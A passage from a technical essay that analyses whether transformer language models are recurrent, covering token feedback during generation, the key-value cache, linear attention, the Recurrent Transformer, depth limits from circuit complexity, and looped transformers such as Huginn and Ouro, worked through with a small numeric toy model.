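During generation, one path does lead from the last layer back to the first. The program picks a token based on the final state, and the next position starts from that token's embedding.

Suppose the toy transformer's vocabulary has four tokens, with embeddings 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the program picks the token whose embedding is closest to the final state. The final state is 6.736, so the program picks the token with embedding 8. Feeding this token back in adds an arrow from h[2,3] to h[0,4], which goes from layer 2 down to layer 0. Numbering the states by position first still works, as it did for the feedback design of Fan and colleagues. The unrolled graph is a row of columns, with the top of each joined to the bottom of the next, and generating more text lengthens the row without creating a cycle. If we fold the graph so that the whole model is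 a single node, its output returns to its input, forming a cycle with a delay of one token.

This arrow exists only for tokens the model generates. During training and prompt processing, the next token comes from the text, regardless of what the model would have predicted.

The chosen token carries very little information about the final state to the next position. If the final state had been 7.5625, as it was after the eviction, the program would also have picked 8, and position 4 would have started from the same embedding. In the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the final state consists of 768 numbers, but the choice of token carries at most 15.6 bits because the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "the" was a close second to "all", but once the program picks "all", the next position gets the same embedding as if "all" had been almost certain.

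Most of what the token leaves out is still available through the cache. Later positions can read keys and values computed from every state except the final one, although they can read each state's keys and values only in the layer above it. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the token also carries the outcome of the draw, which was not in the cache before. In the graph, the random number is one more node with no inputs.

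Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, call the tokens the only thing that persists between runs. They don't count the cache because the model could recompute it from the tokens. They compare the model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard, adding one word every ten seconds and losing all memory of the work after each one. The comparison is correct in that everything can be recovered from the board, but it wrongly suggests that the reasoning behind each word is gone. Lunt's first claim about wiped memory contains the same mistake.

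Levy and colleagues also point out that a token can mean something different to the model than to a reader. A program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 from its own earlier output could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. The text would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the calculation would still work.

This path lets models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer as a token, and the model can then apply all its layers to it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes such tokens as extra computational steps and lasting state, but adds that later computation may not use them.

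*Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) argues that chain of thought can imitate recurrence only if the model's tokens can express the intermediate results. A model that writes in English can describe a chess position, but a model whose only tokens are chess moves can't. A protein model with 20 amino acids as tokens has the same problem.

Some newer designs avoid this limit by skipping the choice of token. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), the model inserts extra positions between tokens. Each takes the preceding state itself as input, and the last of these states also feeds into the computation for the next token. In the toy example, this would be like starting position 4 from 6.736 instead of 8, so the difference between 6.736 and 7.5625 would reach position 4.

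Generated text can also loop by repeating a phrase. Pakniyat proves that this must happen eventually if the program always picks the most probable token and the model can take in only a limited stretch of text. There are finitely many such stretches, so one must recur, and everything after it then repeats. Pakniyat uses this to explain the repetition seen in practice, but the proof doesn't explain why a model would start repeating itself within a page. GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens, and the number of possible texts of that length has more than 4,800 digits. When text does repeat, later values match earlier ones, but no value depends on itself.

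### The cache as the state of a recurrent network

Several papers describe all of this as a recurrence. At each step, the model takes in the cache and a token, and it returns a larger cache and the probabilities for the next token. Pakniyat writes the update as

X[n+1] = φ(X[n], w)

where X is the cache, w is the new token and φ is one run of the model, and proves that this gives the same output as processing the whole text. Oren and colleagues write each layer in the same way and call the transformer a multi-state RNN (recurrent neural network), with one state per token. They note that their argument also holds for programs that don't keep a cache.

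Describing the cache as a recurrent state is correct and has been useful. A recurrent network normally has a state of fixed size, so Oren and colleagues asked what would happen if they limited the number of states in a transformer. This led to their eviction rule. Pakniyat's proof shows that the cache is a sufficient summary of the past, but not that it is a minimal one, as Pakniyat also claims. The list of tokens is also sufficient and takes up far less space.

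An earlier paper changed attention itself. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, start from the fact that softmax takes the exponential of each query–key score, so the program has to keep every key until it knows the query. They replace the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is now a fixed function applied to each vector separately. The program can then add up the keys and values as it goes:

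S[t] = S[t−1] + φ(k[t]) v[t]ᵀ

z[t] = z[t−1] + φ(k[t])

In linear attention, the output is φ(q[t])ᵀS[t] divided by φ(q[t])ᵀz[t]. S and z stay the same size however long the text gets.

The toy transformer is the simplest case, with φ always equal to 1. S is then the sum of the states so far, and z counts them. In layer 2, S goes from 1.5 to 4.25 to 9.417. At position 3, half of 9.417/3 is about 1.569, and adding that to 5.167 again gives 6.736. This calculation uses two stored numbers instead of a growing row. However, later positions can't recover the 2.75 from those two numbers, because many other sets of three numbers also add up to 9.417.

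Katharopoulos and colleagues write that any transformer layer with a causal mask can take this form, in theory even one with softmax attention. In practice a softmax layer can't, because, as they note, the φ that reproduces the exponential has infinitely many entries.

In *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, Mongaras and Larson (2025) expand the exponential of the query-key score x as 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on, and give each term its own running sum. The simplest form of linear attention uses only the x term. If keys and values have 64 numbers each, that term needs a state of 4,096 numbers, the next needs 262,144 and the one after that almost 17 million. Exact softmax attention therefore needs either infinitely many running sums or a list that grows with the text, such as the key-value cache.

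The growing key-value cache makes a transformer recurrent only if we treat the whole cache as one variable. If we call that variable X, it seems to change at every step, and X[3] is computed from X[2]. If we name the cells separately, X[3] contains the cells of X[2] unchanged, plus some new ones. Any program that reads its input in order fits the same recurrent description if we call everything it has read so far its state. For example, a program that reports the median of a growing list takes the old list and a new number and returns a longer list and a median, but this description doesn't explain how the program finds the median.

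Appending to a store also leaves old information unchanged, while transforming a state alters it. Suppose a small recurrent network starts at 0 and replaces its state s with (s + x)/2 for each input x. Given 1, 2 and 4, its state goes from 0.5 to 1.25 to 2.625. The first input's contribution is halved at every step, so it adds only 0.125 to the final state. A transformer's cache would still hold the 1 unchanged after seven hundred tokens, and position 700 could read it directly. The running sums of linear attention fall in between, because they merge the inputs but don't transform what is already there.

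*Memory Caching* (2026) notes that a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory has to forget something as the text grows, whereas a transformer keeps a perfect record but needs a growing cache. *Key-Value Means* (2026) describes an intermediate design whose compressed memory can grow with the square root of the text's length. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that pass a fixed set of memory vectors through the network with each new segment of text and keep the transformed versions. Once a token has gone into such a memory, the model can no longer look it up separately.

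A model can also have both a key-value cache and a recurrent state. The model in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) carries a cache of recent keys and values from token to token, along with a separate vector that it computes anew at each step. The vector would be unnecessary if a cache already did everything that a recurrent state does.

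## How to recognise a real recurrent connection

Any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps has an acyclic unrolled graph. For example, suppose a network starts with a state of 0 and replaces its state s with s² + x for each input x. Given the inputs 1, 2 and 4, its state goes from 0 to 1, then 3, then 13, and its unrolled graph is a chain. Backpropagation through time, the usual way to train recurrent networks, works on the unrolled graph. It makes one copy of the network per step and treats the copies as the layers of a deep feedforward network.

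Recurrent networks are also acyclic once unrolled, so that property can't distinguish them from feedforward ones. In vision research, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) goes further and argues that no task requires recurrence, because every finite recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent. The equivalence holds, but each input length needs its own feedforward network, with three steps for three inputs and a thousand for a thousand. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) accepts the equivalence but points out that an unrolled network isn't always a realistic feedforward one. A 96-layer transformer has the same 96 layers however long the text is, so the useful tests look at how the unrolled graph grows with the length of the text.

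### Three tests

The quickest test for a recurrent connection is to merge the positions in the graph but keep the layers separate. A standard transformer then has one node per layer, and every arrow points to a higher layer. In the squaring network, the single node s has an arrow to itself. A cycle in the merged graph means some value at one position feeds into the same kind of value at a later position.

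Whether the folded graph has a cycle depends on how we write the computation. The averaging network from the discussion of the cache replaces s with (s + x)/2, so its graph has an arrow from s to s. Starting from 0, it ends at 2.625 after the inputs 1, 2 and 4. We can also compute 2.625 as a weighted sum of the inputs, 1/8 + 2/4 + 4/2, and the graph of that formula has no cycle however we fold it.

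A test that depends less on notation is whether the longest chain of nonlinear steps grows with the text. Linear steps don't count because we can merge them. Two steps of the averaging network turn s into s/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/2, which is again a single linear step. A thousand such steps merge in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and ten rounds are enough. Two steps of the squaring network give (s² + x₁)² + x₂, a polynomial of degree 4, and ten steps give one of degree 1,024, so merging saves nothing. In a real transformer each layer counts as one nonlinear step because of the softmax and the MLP. (The toy transformer's equal-weight attention is linear, so it can only stand in for the wiring.)

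The third test is whether training can process all positions at once. Mozer and colleagues define a recurrence step as a sequential dependency that prevents training from running in parallel across the text. The test excludes generation because a standard transformer also generates one token at a time.

### Moving one index

*The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) changes a single index in the standard design. In a standard transformer, layer l+1 uses its input at position u, h[l,u], to compute the keys and values that later positions read. The Recurrent Transformer uses the layer's output, h[l+1,u], instead. Each layer still has its own cache, and nothing else about the layer changes.

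Here is what that does to one layer of the toy transformer.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard layer | 1.5 | 2.75 | 5.167 |
| Recurrent layer | 1.5 | 2.875 | 5.396 |

Position 2 now adds half the mean of 1.5 and 2, which brings it to 2.875, and position 3 adds half the mean of 1.5, 2.875 and 4. We got the same 2.875 earlier from a program that updated the positions one at a time and overwrote the old states. That was a bug in code for a standard transformer, but it is the intended design here.

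The first embedding can now reach position 3 by two routes within one layer. It goes there directly from position 1's output, which carries 1.5 × ⅙ = 0.25, or by way of position 2, which carries 1.5 × ¼ × ⅙ ≈ 0.063. The total is about 0.313, against 0.167 in the standard layer. Oncescu and colleagues prove a general formula for a single layer with equal attention weights. If the layer adds α times the mean, raising the first embedding by 1 raises the output at position k by

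(α/k) × (1 + α/1) × (1 + α/2) × … × (1 + α/(k−1))

The factor α/k is the standard layer's value, and the rest of the formula comes from the extra routes. With α = 0.5, the effect at position 100 is about 0.056, compared with 0.005 in the standard layer. In the averaging network it would be 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Recurrent networks are usually difficult to train because the influence of an early input either becomes negligible or grows uncontrollably over a long chain. The direct routes of attention prevent the first problem, and the formula shows that the second doesn't occur as long as α is below 1. The proof leaves out the MLP and normalisation, so the evidence for real models is that training was stable.

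In the folded graph, each recurrent layer has an arrow to itself. To find the longest path, we can number each state by its layer plus its position. This number rises by at least one along every arrow, and by exactly one when the arrow goes straight up or to the next position. A path from h[0,1] to the top layer at position N therefore has at most N + L − 1 arrows, where L is the number of layers. Paths can be much longer in the Feedback Transformer of Fan and colleagues, because every layer can read the deepest results of earlier positions. A path can climb all L layers at position 1, drop to the bottom at position 2, climb again, and so on.

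| Design | Longest chain | 96 layers, 1,000 tokens | Cycle after folding positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L | 96 | No |
| Recurrent Transformer | N + L − 1 | 1,095 | Yes, within each layer |
| Feedback Transformer | N × L | 96,000 | Yes, from deep layers to shallow ones |

These are upper limits set by the wiring. A trained model may pass very little information along its longest paths, and Oncescu and colleagues find that longer chains have smaller effects.

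### When a position reads its own output

The Recurrent Transformer runs into a circularity that the standard design avoids, because a position also attends to itself. If it used the key and value computed from its own output, it would need that output in order to compute it. At position 1 of the toy example, the layer would become

z = 1 + 0.5z

This equation has a solution, z = 2, but a program can't get it by evaluating the right-hand side once. If the layer added the whole mean instead of half, the equation would be z = 1 + z, which has no solution. With softmax and an MLP in the equation, there might be no solution, one, or several.

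Oncescu and colleagues avoid the equation by giving each position two key-value pairs. The layer first computes a temporary pair from its input, which the position uses only to attend to itself. The layer then computes a second pair from its output and stores it for later positions. Both pairs use the same matrices, so the model gains no parameters. Position 1 then computes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the unrolled graph stays acyclic. The layer-condensed design had the same problem between layers and solved it by preventing positions from attending to themselves.

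Deep equilibrium models, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2019, deliberately use such an equation. Instead of a stack of layers, the model has one function f, and the model's output for an input x is a z that satisfies z = f(z, x). This definition contains a real cycle, since z depends on itself. To run the model, a program starts from a guess and improves it until z and f(z, x) nearly agree, so the computation is again a chain of guesses rather than a cycle.

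The simplest solver applies f again and again, which works for z = 1 + 0.5z. The equation z = 1 + 1.5z also has a solution, z = −2, but applying f repeatedly from a starting guess of 1 gives 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and keeps going up, so finding the solution takes a different solver. Repetition always works if f brings any two different guesses closer together by at least some fixed factor, and in that case there is exactly one solution.

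Training doesn't need the guesses either. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives the effect of the input on the solution:

dz/dx = (∂f/∂x) / (1 − ∂f/∂z)

For z = x + 0.5z, the derivative dz/dx is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which matches the solution z = 2x. For z = x + z, the same formula gives 1/(1 − 1), which is undefined.

If f contains causal attention, the solver can update all positions together, and the number of updates doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. A deep equilibrium model can therefore train in parallel over positions even though its definition contains a cycle. The Recurrent Transformer has no cycle in its unrolled graph, but the graph contains a chain of steps that training has to follow in order.

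### What recurrence gains and costs

Oncescu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 | 2,048 | 2.917 |
| Standard | 12 | 1,408 | 2.896 |
| Standard | 24 | 1,024 | 2.892 |
| Recurrent | 12 | 1,408 | 2.867 |
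| Recurrent | 6 | 2,048 | 2.86 |

The best recurrent model has a quarter of the layers of the best standard one. The gain is small, since lowering the loss from 2.892 to 2.86 raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token only from about 5.5% to 5.7%. The standard models improve as they get deeper, while the recurrent model does no better with 12 layers than with 6, as we would expect if the recurrence were already supplying the depth. Most accuracies on six multiple-choice tests were too close to guessing to be conclusive.

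The recurrent model needs few resources during generation. Both designs produce one token at a time anyway, and the recurrent model's 6 layers of 2,048 numbers need half as much cache as the other design's 24 layers of 1,024.

The Recurrent Transformer is slower to train, and the comparison above holds the number of parameters fixed, not the training time. A standard layer's MLP can process all positions of all texts at once, but the Recurrent Transformer's MLP has to process the positions in order, which takes 512 steps for texts of 512 tokens. One layer's forward pass took about 277 milliseconds for both 32 and 512 texts processed together, because the processor spent most of that time waiting for instructions. Recording the instructions in advance and replaying them cut this to 39 milliseconds for 32 texts and 82 for 512.

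Part of the attention calculation can still run in parallel. The queries come from the layer's input, so they are all available from the start. Once the program has the first four keys and values, it can apply them to queries 5 to 8 together instead of fetching them again for each query. The amount of data moved then grows roughly as N log N instead of N², and the results stay the same apart from rounding. The Feedback Transformer can't do this because its queries at later positions depend on results from deep layers at earlier positions. Fan and colleagues recover some speed by processing more texts at once, since their model needs less memory for each.

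That remedy also has a limit. Oncescu and colleagues used 512 texts of 512 tokens per training update, or about 262,000 tokens, roughly the most that models of this size can learn from efficiently in one update. With texts of 8,192 tokens, the same number of tokens would make only 32 texts, and the processor would have much less to do at each step.

The change of index also means that later positions can no longer read a layer's input directly. A Recurrent Transformer can still imitate a standard one, but the proof needs states three times as long, partly so that each output can include a copy of the input. A Recurrent Transformer can also approximate an ordinary recurrent network if each position attends almost entirely to the one before. Oncescu and colleagues don't claim that training would lead a model to do that.

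### What bounded depth means for tracking a state

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each token of a text swaps two of them. To predict where a cup ends up, a model has to keep track of the cups' arrangement, a state s[t] = f(s[t−1], x[t]), where x[t] is the swap at position t. A recurrent network can do this directly. If a standard transformer computes each arrangement from the last, s[t] has to be in a higher layer than s[t−1], so a 96-layer model runs out of layers after about 96 swaps. Mozer and colleagues regard this as the transformer's basic weakness.

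A transformer can process many parts of a sequence in parallel instead of going one step at a time. A simple example is computing parity, which is whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, one layer can compute the parity of each pair, giving 1 0 1 0. The next layer combines these into 1 1, and a third gives 0, so the number of ones is even. This takes log₂ n layers for n bits, so 10 layers are enough for a thousand bits and 20 for a million.

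The same trick works for the cups. Two swaps combine into one rearrangement, and two rearrangements combine into another. Each rearrangement is just a list of five places. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that about log n layers are enough for any regular language, meaning any pattern a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The trick fails when the combined update has no short description, as with the squaring network.

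If a model with 96 layers fails to track a few hundred swaps, lack of depth is probably not the reason. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not have found them.

Mozer and colleagues' opening example needs the same care. They asked Gemini 3, a Google model, to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The model failed to track a state, but both earlier answers were in the text and available even to the first layer, so depth can't have been much of an obstacle after two guesses.

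For texts of unlimited length, there is a stricter result. It uses TC0, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate reports whether at least k of its inputs are 1. Oncescu and colleagues cite work by Merrill and others showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve anything outside this class. (The proofs assume numbers of limited precision.)

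Log₂ n layers are enough to compute parity but not necessary, because parity is in TC0. One level of gates tests whether the row has at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. Adding the results with alternating signs gives the parity, so for four ones, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The ability to count is essential here, because circuits of fixed depth with only AND, OR and NOT gates need more than any polynomial number of gates to compute parity. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this. Attention can count because an average over positions gives the proportion of ones.

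Tracking the cups is a harder problem, among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with about log n levels for inputs of length n. This argument proves a limit only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes. In that case, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through texts of every length.

Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but the question appears to be still open in December 2026. A commenter on a June post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) said that a lower bound of the kind needed, for TC0 or NC1, would be really impressive from an AI. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, OpenAI's 24 November paper on matrix multiplication may contain the first lower bound for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than the input. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams,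 who noticed this, say the proof implies that checking a list of length n for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require proving that no power of n is enough gates for some problem in NC1, although only for threshold circuits of fixed depth.

Other results from the autumn give us reason to trust unproved assumptions less. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two conjectures about the speed of basic algorithms, all of which researchers had long used as working assumptions. The assumption about TC0 and NC1 could also be refuted, but the rule that a layer's results reach only deeper layers doesn't depend on it.

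### Sorting the designs

Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by the axis along which the recurrent connection runs and by how many input tokens the model takes in per recurrence step. The connection can run along the depth axis, from a deeper layer back to a shallower one, or along the step axis, from one input step to the next.

| Recurrence axis | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
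|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Looped transformers | No example found | No example found |
| Step | Block-recurrent transformers | Linear attention, Mamba, DeltaNet | DeltaProduct |
| Depth and step | Recurrent Memory Transformer | Feedback Transformer | Coconut |

The Recurrent Transformer isn't in their table, but it would belong in the middle cell, since its arrows stay within a layer and it takes in one token per step.

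Several entries in the table don't meet the paper's strict definition because they process all positions in parallel. Looped transformers do this, and linear attention, Mamba and DeltaNet do it during training. It is safer to use the table only to see where the arrows go, and to apply the tests separately.

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that carries a fixed-size state from one position to the next and updates it with a linear rule. Folding the positions together gives a cycle, but the linear steps combine into a single linear step, so the number of successive nonlinear steps doesn't grow with the length of the text. Mozer and colleagues report that state-space models with linear updates are in general no more expressive than an ordinary transformer. Mamba's rule scales each number in the state separately, so it can't move one number into another's place.

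DeltaNet also has a linear rule, but it multiplies its state by a matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a key of length 1. In the original version β is at most 1, so the matrix can only shrink or erase the part of the state that lies along k. A later version lets β go up to 2. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix is

0 1
1 0

which swaps two numbers. A chain of such matrices can follow the cups, one swap per token, and the matrices merge in pairs, so training still runs in parallel. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this version of DeltaNet can track a state that a standard transformer can't, although it contains no recurrence step in the strict sense. The parallel-training test tells us whether a model can apply an arbitrary update at every token. Some useful updates don't need that much.

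Coconut is a latent-thought model. Before it writes an answer, it runs several times, feeding its final state back in as the next input instead of a token. Each of these "thoughts" adds a full pass through the layers to the longest chain, and training has to compute them in order. But the model still reads the prompt in parallel, so the chain grows with the number of thoughts, not the length of the prompt. With 96 layers and six thoughts, the chain is 7 × 96 = 672 steps long.

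## What changes when layers share weights

A looped transformer sends its states through the same layers several times within one forward pass. This is a form of weight tying, which means using the same parameters in more than one layer.

The toy transformer already has tied weights, because both its layers add half the mean. If the second layer added a third of the mean instead, the final states would be 2, 3.458 and 6.213 instead of 2.25, 3.8125 and 6.736. The nine nodes and the arrows between them would stay the same, since each state would still depend on the same earlier states.

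The graph shows the tying only if we add the weights as nodes. In the tied version, the factor of one half is a single node, α, with arrows into all six states above the embeddings. In the untied version, each layer has its own node, with arrows from α₁ into the three states of layer 1 and from α₂ into the three states of layer 2. A forward pass doesn't change any weights, so no arrow leads into these nodes and they can't be part of a cycle.

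Tying weights changes how training updates them. Position 1 attends only to itself, so its final state is (1 + α)² = 2.25. Raising α by 0.01 raises this to about 2.28, and each layer accounts for half the increase. Training adds the two contributions and adjusts the shared α once, whereas with untied weights it can adjust α₁ and α₂ by different amounts. In both cases, training computes new weights from the old ones, so it adds no cycle.

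Diagrams of looped transformers usually show each shared layer once, with an arrow from the last one back to the first. In this folded graph, the returning arrow leads to the next repetition. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, unroll the graph by giving every run of a layer its own node. They had to adapt their software to do this, because a standard tool for recording a model's states keeps only those of the last repetition and gives no warning.

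A key-value cache also has to store the keys and values from each run of a layer separately, because the second run multiplies different states by the same matrices and so produces different keys and values. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a standard cache stores a set for every layer and every repetition, so four repetitions take four times the memory.

### Sharing a rule doesn't make it settle

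If we start from 1 and keep adding half the current value, we get 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on without limit. If we keep subtracting half instead, we get 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on towards 0. A sequence can also approach a limit when the rule changes at each step. For example, starting from 1 and subtracting a half of the current value, then a third, then a quarter gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and continuing this pattern approaches 0.

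In the first two sequences, each step multiplies the state by a fixed factor, 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other. A linear rule settles from any starting point if this factor is between −1 and 1. When the state is a vector, the factor becomes a matrix, and the matrix's spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) has to be below 1.

If a rule only shrinks the state, every input ends up at 0. Many looped models avoid this by adding the input again at every repetition. With e as the input, the deep equilibrium example is the rule h → 0.5h + e, which settles at 2e from any starting state.

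### From the Universal Transformer to Loopie

The design goes back to Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues' *Universal Transformers* (2018). Their model applies one layer to all positions in parallel, then applies it again to the results. At each repetition it adds a vector that encodes the repetition number, so the shared layer can behave differently in early and late repetitions. They trained it to copy strings of 40 digits and tested it on strings of 400. It got 91% of the characters right, against 53% for a standard transformer, but only 35% of whole strings.

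*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first two layers, the prelude, turn the embeddings into a vector e at each position. A core of four layers then runs repeatedly, starting from a random state. Before each repetition, the model concatenates e with the current state, and a learned matrix maps the result back to the normal length. Two final layers, the coda, prepare the state for predicting the next token. In the unrolled graph, e has an arrow into every repetition. Most of these arrows skip several layers, but all lead upward.

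Huginn's training varies the number of repetitions at random, so users can choose the number after training. *LoopCD* (2026) distinguishes the number of layers a model stores from the number it runs. Huginn stores 8 layers, 4 of which repeat. With 32 repetitions, it runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Ouro, the model family in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), runs its whole stack of layers four times, with no prelude, coda or re-injection. Its models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match the results of standard models with up to 12 billion.

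Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, object that four repetitions also multiply the computation needed for training by about four, so the larger Ouro should in fairness be compared with a standard model of about 10.4 billion parameters. If they are right, Ouro saves memory more than computation. Their own model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and runs each layer twice before going on to the next.

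| Model | Layers stored | Order of the runs | Layers run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 32 repetitions | 8 | 2 once, 4 repeated as a group, 2 once | 132 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | whole stack, four times | 192 |
| Loopie-20B | 27 | each layer twice in a row | 54 |

Gao and colleagues report that Loopie substantially outperforms a standard 30-billion-parameter model given the same measured training time. They estimate that Loopie does about 42% more computation in that time, so part of the gain comes from using the hardware better.

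They also write that repeating the whole stack introduces "cyclic dependencies". These dependencies are between groups of processors, each of which holds some of the layers. The last group has to send its results back to the first, so a graph with one node per group would contain a cycle, although the graph of the values doesn't.

### Stopping rules

Some looped models vary the number of repetitions with the input. In one version of the Universal Transformer, the model computes a halting probability for each position after every repetition, and stops updating a position once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. The model then copies that position's state forward unchanged until every position has stopped or the model reaches a maximum number of repetitions.

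If an adaptive rule decides how many times the shared layers repeat, the number of nodes depends on the input. The decision to continue is computed from the current state and affects only later steps, so the arrows still point upward. Without a maximum, the repetitions might never end, but they still wouldn't form a cycle.

It is less clear whether models learn to use more repetitions on harder inputs. On a set of simple reading questions, Dehghani and colleagues found an average of 2.3 repetitions when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested the same kind of rule on the task of deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The number of repetitions barely grew with the distance between the points, and accuracy fell to chance when they were eight or more steps apart.

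Ouro has a learned exit gate. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that Ouro's developers first trained the gate with a term that favours spreading exits evenly over the repetitions, then trained it on whether another repetition lowers the loss. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) found that most tokens still exit after two or three repetitions, depending on the threshold, and that neighbouring tokens tend to exit together. These results undermine the claim that Ouro adjusts its computation to difficulty.

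A stopping rule that needs no training can work better than a trained one. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) stopped repeating the layers for each token once its predicted probabilities barely changed. This matched the quality of eight repetitions with an average of 4.94, while a trained rule needed 7.99. The rule has not yet reduced running time, and the result comes from a single small model with 57 million parameters.

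### Which trained models settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on 256 school maths problems. They measured how far each layer's output at every repetition was from its output at repetition 128. The distance shrank rapidly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to a looped one by further training, but Ouro's outputs kept drifting. All four models share weights across repetitions, so weight sharing can't explain the difference.

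The layers in a core can settle at different states. Suppose a core has two layers, where the first adds an input of 3 and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, repeated passes through the core produce the states 3, 1.5, 4.5, 2.25, 5.25, 2.625 and so on. The first layer's output settles at 6 and the second's at 3. Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever the core reaches a fixed point, each of its layers does too.

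They call this trajectory "cyclic" because the same values repeat, but it isn't a cycle in the computation graph. Each 6 is a new node computed from the 3 before it, just as a repeated phrase in generated text consists of new tokens.

Re-injection is part of the reason some models settle. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with several arrangements of layer norm. None was stable without re-injection, and most were stable with it, although Ouro's arrangement wasn't. In a linear approximation that leaves out attention and the MLP, a residual stream without re-injection multiplies the old state by exactly 1. In three converted models, the measured spectral radius was between 0.45 and 0.52.

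They also trained small models in which they could set this factor directly, using at most 16 repetitions in training. When the models ran past 16 repetitions with a factor of 1, the states kept growing and the predictions got worse. With a factor of 0.25, both stayed steady.

Training also affects how well a model handles extra repetitions. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained models with five repetitions and then ran them for 64. The extra repetitions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25% when training had backpropagated through all five repetitions, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated through only the last two. Backpropagating through fewer repetitions gives the model less opportunity to rely on the exact path it takes.

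Tokens settle after different numbers of repetitions. In Logan's model, the average KL divergence between successive predictions fell from 0.39 at the second repetition to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. Half the tokens had settled by the sixth repetition, but about 10% were still changing at the eighth. Huang and colleagues found that later tokens in Huginn can settle before earlier ones.

A settled state still depends on the input. Wang and Reid replaced Huginn's e with the e from a similar prompt partway through 16 repetitions, in some runs as late as the twelfth. In all 30 runs, Huginn's final answer was the one for the new prompt. The rule h → 0.5h + e behaves the same way. If e changes from 1 to 3 after the state has reached 2, the state moves to 6.

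### A deeper network or one program

We can describe a looped transformer as a deeper network that reuses its weights, or as one program run repeatedly. In 2018, Dehghani and colleagues noted that with a fixed number of repetitions, their model is equivalent to a multi-layer transformer with tied parameters. But they thought it might be more informative to see it as a row of recurrent networks, one per position, that run in parallel and read each other's states.

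Wang and Reid looked for signs of each description in Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. They measured how a small change to the state after one layer run affects a later state, and averaged this effect over 1,000 short texts. The effect is the total multiplier along the paths in the toy transformer, and a matrix called a Jacobian in a real model. They compared these matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

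When they measured effects on Ouro's final output, they found no sign of tying. Matrices for different runs of the same layer had an average similarity of 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs of runs. Tying did appear when they measured effects on the end of a nearby repetition. In Ouro, matrices for runs at the same distance from the ends of their repetitions had a similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 when the distances differed. In Huginn, the matrices leading to the end of repetition 8 and those leading to the end of repetition 12 had a similarity of 0.9991. Misaligning them by one repetition lowered this to 0.43.

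A four-layer version of the toy transformer shows why these results are compatible. At position 1, every layer multiplies its input by 1.5. A change made before the first layer is multiplied by about 5.06 by the end, but a change made before the last layer is multiplied by only 1.5. Every layer does the same thing to its input, but its effect on the final state depends on how many layers come after it.

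The figure of 0.9991 is weak evidence about what Huginn computes in its early repetitions. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons of this kind always find a match once a model has settled, because each repetition then applies the same function to the same state. In several of Wang and Reid's examples, Huginn's answer was readable by the second or third repetition, well before the eighth.

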